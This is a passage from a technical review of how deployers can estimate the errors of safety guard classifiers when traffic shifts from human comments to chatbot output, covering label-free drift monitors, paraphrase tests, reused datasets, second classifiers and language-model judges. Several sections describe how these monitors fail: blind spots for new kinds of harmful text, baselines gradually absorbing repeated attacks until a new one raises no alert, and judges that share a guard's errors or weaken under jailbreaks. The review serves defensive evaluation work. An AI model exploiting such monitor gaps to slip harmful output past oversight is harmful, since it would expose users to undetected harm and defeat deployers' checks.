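In the running example with a stable calibration curve, F is 6.5%, u is 1.8% and v is 42%, which gives a miss rate of 30%. The calculation is the same as averaging the guard's scores, except that the probabilities are based on more information.

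That additional information matters most for misses. Sandoval and Topcu used the probes to overturn verdicts that were probably wrong. For Llama Guard 3 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts with model replies, this recovered 70% of the missed unsafe items, compared with 22% for probes that read only the guard's confidence score. The guard had confidently labelled many of the missed texts "safe", so its score gave little sign of the error. Every method in this section that uses only the guard's scores has this limit.

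The probes were far better calibrated than the correctness models in *CorrectGuard*, with an ECE of 0.011 to 0.014. But the test items came from the same datasets as the training items. Sandoval and Topcu accept that the probes may lose their calibration when traffic changes, and their proof that averaging gives the right error rate applies only while the probes stay calibrated.

### Label-free alerts from the probes

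The monitor therefore counts suspicious verdicts instead of averaging probabilities. For each of the two kinds of verdict, it tracks how many have an estimated probability of being correct below 0.5, and how many below 0.95. A sequential test raises an alert when any of these four counts stays too far above its usual rate.

They tested the monitor on prompts and replies from WildGuardMix, with Llama Guard 3 as the guard. After 2,000 ordinary items, they mixed in a category of harm absent from the probes' training data, such as fraud or disinformation. Its share rose steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items. They repeated the test for ten categories with ten random seeds each, and the monitor gave an alert in all 100 runs. The median share of new material at the first alert was 11.5%, which the stream reached about 7,300 items after the mixing began. About 420 of those items came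 from the new category.

In each of these runs, the first alert came from the passed texts, correctly pointing to misses. Sandoval and Topcu also built two streams from acceptable items that the guard wrongly flagged. The monitor gave an alert in all 20 runs on these streams, from the flagged texts. A deployer can therefore tell which kind of error has probably increased, unlike with an alert on the overall distribution of scores.

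As a plain detector, however, the probe monitor was barely better than a much simpler method, a KS test on the guard's scores. The KS test also detected all 100 changes, at a median share of 13.4%, and gave no false alerts on 90 streams without a change, while the probe monitor gave 14. Sandoval and Topcu also adapted ATC as a monitor, and it gave a false alert on all 90 because the share of texts below its confidence threshold rose slightly, from 6.1% when they set the monitor up to 7.3% in later traffic of the same kind.

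The monitor can't detect changes that leave its counts the same. If the probes can't distinguish a new kind of harmful text from text that the guard passes correctly, the guard will miss it and no count will rise. The monitor can also come to treat harmful traffic as normal. Each alert led to labelling and usually to an update of the probes, after which the monitor used the current mix of traffic as its baseline. Two of five simulations of repeated attacks ended with a new attack that triggered no alert. In one of them, more than half of the baseline traffic by then was material from earlier attacks. Nobody collected labels without an alert, so whether the last attack did any damage is unknown.

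The experiment also did not test how the monitor reacts to harmless changes. The 90 comparison streams contained no change at all, and every stream with a change contained many guard errors. A rise in crime fiction or medical questions might trigger the same alerts. The method needs access to the guard's internal numbers, so it cannot be used with commercial services that return only a verdict or a score.

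### Tests for harmful shift only

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to avoid alerts about harmless changes by testing whether a model's errors have become more frequent, rather than whether its inputs have changed. Earlier attempts used signals such as prediction confidence or, in the work of Ginsberg and colleagues, disagreement between models. Amoukou and colleagues regard these as heuristics that may work well in some settings but offer no guarantees.

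Their own method extends a test by Podkopaev and Ramdas that needs labels for the new data. It replaces the labels with a second model, called an error estimator:

1. Train the estimator on labelled reference data to predict how wrong the main model is on each input.
2. On other labelled data, choose a cutoff so that most inputs above it are real errors.
3. In use, track the share of new inputs above the cutoff.
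4. Raise an alert when that share exceeds the reference error rate by more than a chosen tolerance plus allowances for uncertainty.

The estimator sometimes marks an input as an error when the main model is right about it. The method assumes that such mistakes don't become more common in use. Suppose a guard is wrong on 6.2% of reference texts, and the estimator wrongly marks 1% of all reference texts. If the estimator later marks 8% of machine texts, the assumption implies that at most 1% of the texts are wrongly marked. The guard is then wrong on at least 7% of them, which is worse than its 6.2% on reference texts. Under this assumption, the probability of a false alert stays below a chosen limit, however long the monitor runs.

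The estimator can be quite inaccurate. Amoukou and colleagues tested it on tabular data on house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and health. They removed certain groups from the training data, such as most cases with a high value of one feature, and gradually brought them back later. The estimators explained less than 30% of the variation in the model's errors, yet they identified 40% to 90% of the large errors. Of the inputs marked as having large errors, fewer than 20% were marked wrongly on the reference data. After the change, that share was almost always below 25%, though it reached 40% in some cases.

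Both parts of this scheme are doubtful for a guard moved to machine text. An estimator trained on comments may have learned that the guard is often wrong about sarcasm and nearly always right about swearing. If a chatbot then writes compliments that contain swear words and the guard wrongly flags them, the estimator won't mark these errors, and no alert will follow. The guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it limits only false alerts. The chatbot may also write many harmless texts that resemble the guard's old mistakes. If the guard classifies these correctly, the assumption fails and the resulting alert is false. The deployer would have to label some machine text to check for either problem.

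### Evidence on a move from human to machine text

None of these studies tested a method on a guard that moves from human comments to machine text. In their CivilComments tests, Garg and colleagues used only human comments, and Sahoo and colleagues did the same but added noise. The other tests of agreement and harmful shift used mostly images or tables of numbers. *CorrectGuard* tested shifts between safety datasets, and *Regime-Conditional Verification* introduced new categories of harm into a stream of prompts with replies. That stream is the closest to a chatbot's traffic, but the paper's probes had already been trained on labelled replies, which a deployer with only labelled comments doesn't have.

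The missing experiment would take fairly little work, because Detoxify is open, labelled comments are public, and *HATEBENCH* contains 7,838 labelled machine texts apart from refusals. A researcher could set up each method on the comments, estimate Detoxify's errors on each language model's texts, and compare the estimates with the labels. The GPT-4 texts would be an especially useful test, because the guards made so many mistakes on them and those mistakes were so hard to detect from the scores alone.

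## Substitutes for fresh labels

A deployer can't tell from the guard's scores whether the guard passes 40 or 230 harmful texts in every 10,000, and so needs evidence from outside it. Human labels on the machine text would be the best evidence. Cheaper substitutes are old labels carried over to rewritten comments, machine text that other researchers have already labelled, a second classifier, and a general-purpose language model acting as a judge. All of these have errors, and the most serious are those they share with the guard.

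### Rewriting labelled comments

A language model can rewrite labelled human comments in its own style. If the rewriting never changes whether a comment is harmful, the old labels still apply, and the deployer can measure the guard's errors on the new versions. The comparison is precise because each comment serves as its own control. Suppose a guard flags 50 of 1,000 acceptable comments. After rewriting, it flags 75 that it had passed and passes 15 that it had flagged. The false alarm rate has risen from 5% to 11%, and the standard error of this 6-point rise is

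√[75 + 15 − (75 − 15)²/1,000] / 1,000 = 0.9 points.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, ran a similar test on six guards from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. At least one paraphrase flipped the verdict for fewer than 1% of the replies that a guard had confidently classified as safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently classified as unsafe. Some of the rates for unsafe replies were round numbers such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that there were few of these replies. Unusual styles, such as legalese and pirate talk, flipped 6% to 49% of the confident "safe" verdicts. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, although both are refusals.

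The weak point is the check that a paraphrase keeps its original label. Pinneri and Louizos used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to write the paraphrases and to reject those that changed the meaning. In a test on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs the model accepted were similar enough. Keeping only its most confident classifications raised this to 92%, but it then recognised just 6.5% of the similar pairs. In one of their examples, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", and the guard's safety score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. Many readers would call only the second sentence hostile, so the guard may have been right to score it differently.

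Even a perfect check that a rewrite keeps the meaning wouldn't guarantee that the original label still applies. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a system in which a language model turns hate speech into non-hateful text and then verifies that the content is the same. A rewriter could make harmful comments harmless by accident. Suppose a guard catches 320 of 400 harmful comments before rewriting and 240 afterwards. Its detection rate seems to have dropped from 80% to 60%. If the rewriter made 60 of the comments harmless and the guard correctly passed them, the true rate on the remaining 340 is 71%. It helps to have a person read each original and its rewrite where the guard's verdict changed, because wrong labels there distort the comparison most.

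Smaller edits are less likely to change a comment's correct label. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, changed only the pronouns in human-labelled comments. Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, classified "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Nobody would expect that edit to make a toxic comment acceptable. But each such test covers only one cue.

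Rewritten comments may also differ from real model answers in ways that matter to the guard. A comment on a news story is still an opinion after a model has polished it, whereas a chatbot's reply responds to a request, may run to several hundred words, and often contains warnings or a refusal. A safety-trained model may soften or refuse to rewrite the worst comments, leaving a milder set of harmful texts. The method therefore measures only the effect of style. *Guarding the Meaning* doesn't measure even the effect of changing from human to machine style, because its original replies also came from a language model.

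### Reusing labelled machine text

Public collections of machine text already have labels, so a deployer can run the guard on them and calculate its error rates directly. But the collections differ in what is labeled. The table combines descriptions from Hu, Shen and colleagues and from *PolicyMem* (2026), a paper on applying safety policies to language models.

| Collection | What people or models labelled | What the label records |
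|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Statements about social groups | Toxicity from 1 to 5 |
| BeaverTails | Questions with their answers | Any of 14 categories of harm |
| WildGuardMix | Prompts and replies | Harmful or not, with 13 categories in *PolicyMem*'s version |
| HateBenchSet | Texts about 34 identity groups | Hate speech as the United Nations defines it |

A guard that follows a different definition from the dataset's will seem to make mistakes when it is only applying its own rules. Working instructions for a weapon aren't hate speech, so HateBenchSet can't show whether a guard would catch them. Pinneri and Louizos measured 81% accuracy on BeaverTails for the larger Granite Guardian and 48% for the larger ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's narrower policy probably explains much of the gap.

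Labels can also be disputable under any definition. *CourtGuard* (2026), which proposes a guard that looks up written policies, lists a reply that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes but is labelled safe in its source dataset. Converting labels into a common format can hide such problems. Hu counted ToxiGen scores of 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as acceptable, and dropped every text that scored 3. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the borderline texts on which a guard is most likely to err. For another benchmark, *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) relabelled existing safety datasets and had people settle the disputed cases. This brings back some of the labelling a deployer hoped to avoid.

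Older test sets are also limited by the age of the models that generated their text. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the HateBenchSet procedure on nine models, with the same kinds of prompt and the same two jailbreaks. The current version of GPT-4 and two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, produced no hateful texts. GPT-5-nano declined 1,521 of 1,836 times. Mistral-Instruct produced 1,253 hateful texts. The zeros show only that the old jailbreaks no longer work on some models, which may still be able to write hateful text. But whatever harmful text they do write is unlikely to resemble the abuse that GPT-4 produced under those jailbreaks, so the old miss rates are a poor guide to how often a guard would miss it. Newer collections have the same problem. The replies in Aegis 2.0, for example, come from Mistral-7B, according to *Configurable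 Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026).

A guard may also have been trained on the collection. Sandoval and Topcu point out that WildGuardMix is the training distribution of the guard WildGuard, which already performs near its ceiling on that data. A deployer should exclude such overlaps and then calculate the guard's errors separately for each generating model. If the false alarm rate stays within a few points across several generators, the deployer has some reason to expect a similar rate on the next one. If it varies as widely as Perspective's did in *HATEBENCH*, an average over old generators will not reliably predict the rate on a new one.

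### Adding a second classifier

A second classifier can search the deployer's own machine text for harm that the guard passed. In the running example, the guard passes 9,350 of 10,000 texts. Of these, 40 are harmful under label shift, and 230 are harmful if half of the harmful texts look acceptable. If the second classifier also catches 80% of harmful texts and flags 5% of acceptable ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the guard's, it will flag about 498 of the passed texts in the label-shift case and 640 in the other, so the two cases no longer look the same.

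Now suppose that the second classifier learned from similar comments and also scores polite hostility like acceptable text. In the case with 230 misses, 190 are polite and 40 resemble ordinary abuse. The second classifier flags

0.05 × 190 + 0.80 × 40 + 0.05 × 9,120 = 498

texts, exactly as under label shift. A second opinion with the same blind spot adds nothing.

With enough classifiers, a deployer could try to estimate all the error rates without any labels. Three classifiers divide the texts into eight combinations of verdicts, whose shares provide seven independent numbers to estimate seven unknowns: the prevalence, and a false alarm rate and detection rate for each classifier. Medical researchers call this a latent class model and use it when no perfect test for a disease exists. The solution depends on the classifiers' mistakes being unrelated among the harmful texts and among the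 acceptable ones. In a simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that the estimates were biased when tests shared errors and the model assumed they didn't, but the biased model still did much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect.

### Using a language model as judge

A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives a text and a written definition of harm and returns a verdict. Unlike most guards, it can apply the deployer's own definition. Sandoval and Topcu reported that GPT-5-Nano's verdicts agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.84 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.77 on WildGuardMix.

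An audit of passed texts depends mainly on the judge's false alarm rate, because nearly all of those texts are acceptable. Judges are weaker at avoiding false alarms than at catching unacceptable texts. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, compared a judge with human annotators on 500 replies. The judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe replies but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, or 14%, often because of their topic. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label their texts and first tested it on the original HateBenchSet, where it caught 92% of the hateful texts and flagged about 18% of the acceptable ones. Its disagreement with human labels ranged from 6% on GPT-3.5 texts to 17% on GPT-4 texts and 29% on OPT texts, so a judge's errors can depend on the generating model, as a guard's do.

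*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a worse result for four safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, which were on average only slightly better than chance at identifying harmful replies to jailbreak attempts. The test was unusually hard because people had labelled only replies that another judge had already called harmful. The result is a reason for caution about judges under attack, but it does not estimate their accuracy on ordinary traffic.

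Judges can also rely on false cues. Yue compared language models with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic comments that had no "you" or similar form of address, and 51% of those with at least four. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven language models flagged comments with "you" too often. In conversations between people and chatbots, however, one such word did not change Haiku's false alarms, so a bias found on comments may not carry over to machine text either.

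### Correcting for the judge's errors

If people have measured a judge's false alarm rate a and detection rate d, the deployer can correct the judge's count with the prevalence formula used for the guard, subtracting a from the share judged harmful and dividing the result by d − a. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in a and d. They show that the correction remains valid when prevalence changes, assuming a and d stay the same. This is the label-shift assumption applied to the judge.

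They also compare using a fixed number of human labels to measure and correct for the judge's errors with using them to estimate the harmful share directly. By their formula, correcting a judge with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% gives the more precise estimate only if between about 8% and 87% of the texts are harmful, even when the deployer can run the judge on an unlimited number of texts. Among texts that a guard has passed, the harmful share should be far below 8%, so direct labelling is more precise.

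Borrowing error rates measured on another model's output can make an estimate worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that the correction divides any mismatch in the rates by d − a, so the mismatch has a larger effect when the judge is weak. With Mistral Large judging answers to biology questions, d − a was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In at least one case, sharing error rates led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The paper recommends measuring d − a separately for each model before sharing any rates, which still requires labels for each model.

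The correction can also enlarge a false trend. In Yue's data, the crowd's labels showed toxicity falling by 0.12 percentage points with each level of reply depth, while Haiku's verdicts showed it rising by 0.93. Deeper replies address someone more often, which triggers Haiku's bias. Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates increased the false rise to 2.02 points. The division is meant to undo the blurring caused by random errors, but these errors varied with reply depth. A deployer comparing two chatbots with one judge runs the same risk if one chatbot uses more of the words that cause the judge's errors.

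### When judge and guard miss the same texts

A guard looks better than it is when it shares errors with the reference used to check it. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a numerical example from medicine. A new test detects 80% of patients. The reference test detects only 50% but never gives a false positive. If the two tests' errors are unrelated, the new test detects 80% of the patients whom the reference test finds, which is the correct rate. If their results have a correlation of 0.4 among patients, 48% of all patients test positive on both, and the apparent detection rate is 48/50 = 96%. In the same way, a guard that misses one harmful text in five could seem to miss one in twenty-five. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several standard corrections for an imperfect reference in simulations, and all of them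 performed poorly when the errors were related.

Language models do share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had ten judges based on five open-weight models choose the better of two responses. The average correlation ρ between their errors was 0.21. The number of independent judges that would give equally precise evidence is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5.

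Better judges did not make more independent errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly more than 90% of the time on a general benchmark, but their errors correlated at 0.56. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, where safety matters, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. A majority vote of the three was right only 68% of the time. Errors were about as correlated between models from different providers as between models from the same provider. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

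Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a separate class of judge called decision models, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The most encouraging result comes from Hossain and colleagues, who found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier and open-weight judges on the general benchmark, so models of very different ability may complement each other. In all these experiments, the judges chose between responses or graded them, and none measured how often a judge misses the texts that a particular guard has passed.

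The judge's relationship to the chatbot also matters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own provider, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. It seems prudent to choose a judge from a different provider than the chatbot's and with a different underlying model than the guard's.

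### An audit of 2,000 unflagged texts

Suppose a deployer draws 2,000 texts at random from those the guard passed and gives them to a judge with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% (in medical terms, 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity). Under label shift, about 9 of the 2,000 are harmful. If half of the harmful texts look acceptable, about 49 are. The judge should then report

0.90 × 8.6 + 0.05 × 1,991.4 = 107 texts in the first case and

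0.90 × 49.2 + 0.05 × 1,950.8 = 142 in the second.

Each count has a standard deviation of about 10 or 11, so a gap of 35 would usually be enough to tell the cases apart if the deployer knew the judge's false alarm rate exactly. The table shows how the expected count changes if the rate is off by two percentage points.

| Judge's false alarm rate | Reported under label shift (9 harmful) | Reported if half of harmful texts look acceptable (49 harmful) |
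|---|---|---|
| 3% | 67 | 103 |
| 5% | 107 | 142 |
| 7% | 147 | 181 |

An error of two percentage points in the assumed rate shifts each count by about 40, more than the gap between the cases. If the deployer corrects for 5% but the true rate is 7%, a report of 147 texts leads to an estimate of 55 harmful texts when there are only 9. With a true rate of 3%, the same correction to a report of 103 gives an estimate of 3 when there are 49. The assumed 5% is also optimistic compared with the 14% and 18% in *SARSteer* and the study by Becker and colleagues.

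The counts also change if the judge shares the guard's blind spots. Of the 49 harmful texts, about 41 are the polite kind that the guard can't recognise. If the judge caught only half of those, it would report about 126 texts, and the correction would give 30 harmful texts instead of 49. If it treated all 41 like acceptable texts, it would report 107, the same number as under label shift.

To measure the judge's false alarm rate to within two points, people would have to label about 460 acceptable machine texts. They could instead label 500 unflagged texts and not use the judge. They should find about 2 harmful texts under label shift and 12 if the guard's errors have changed. If the deployer concludes that the errors have changed whenever the count is six or more, the chance of a wrong decision is about 2% either way. Wrongly marking 1% of acceptable texts as harmful would add five to the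 count, but a second reader can check the few texts marked harmful.

Such an audit would settle which of the two cases is closer to the truth, but it would measure the detection rate only roughly. If 12 of 500 sampled unflagged texts are harmful, the harmful share of all unflagged texts is between 1.2% and 4.2% with 95% confidence, or 116 to 392 misses per 10,000 outputs. If a separate sample of flagged texts shows that about 170 flags per 10,000 outputs are correct, the detection rate is between 30% and 59%, clearly below the 80% measured on comments. If the audit found only two harmful texts, the detection rate would be between 54% and 97%, so the deployer couldn't rule out a large drop.

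A judge can still make the human audit more efficient by helping to choose the texts. But if people check only the texts that the judge calls harmful, the count leaves out any harm the judge missed. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes this error in medicine, where doctors verify positive results more often than negative ones and so overestimate a test's detection rate. Yue corrects for this by giving every text a known chance of human labelling, with higher chances where a label is most informative, and weighting each result by one over that chance.

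In the audit, people could label every text that the judge calls harmful and a random 300 of the rest, counting each of the 300 as about six texts. If the judge performs as stated and 49 texts are harmful, this takes about 440 labels and estimates the number of harmful texts with a standard error of 5. Labeling 500 texts chosen at random would give a standard error of 12. If the judge misses all the polite texts, the standard error rises to about 14, but the estimate is still correct on average.
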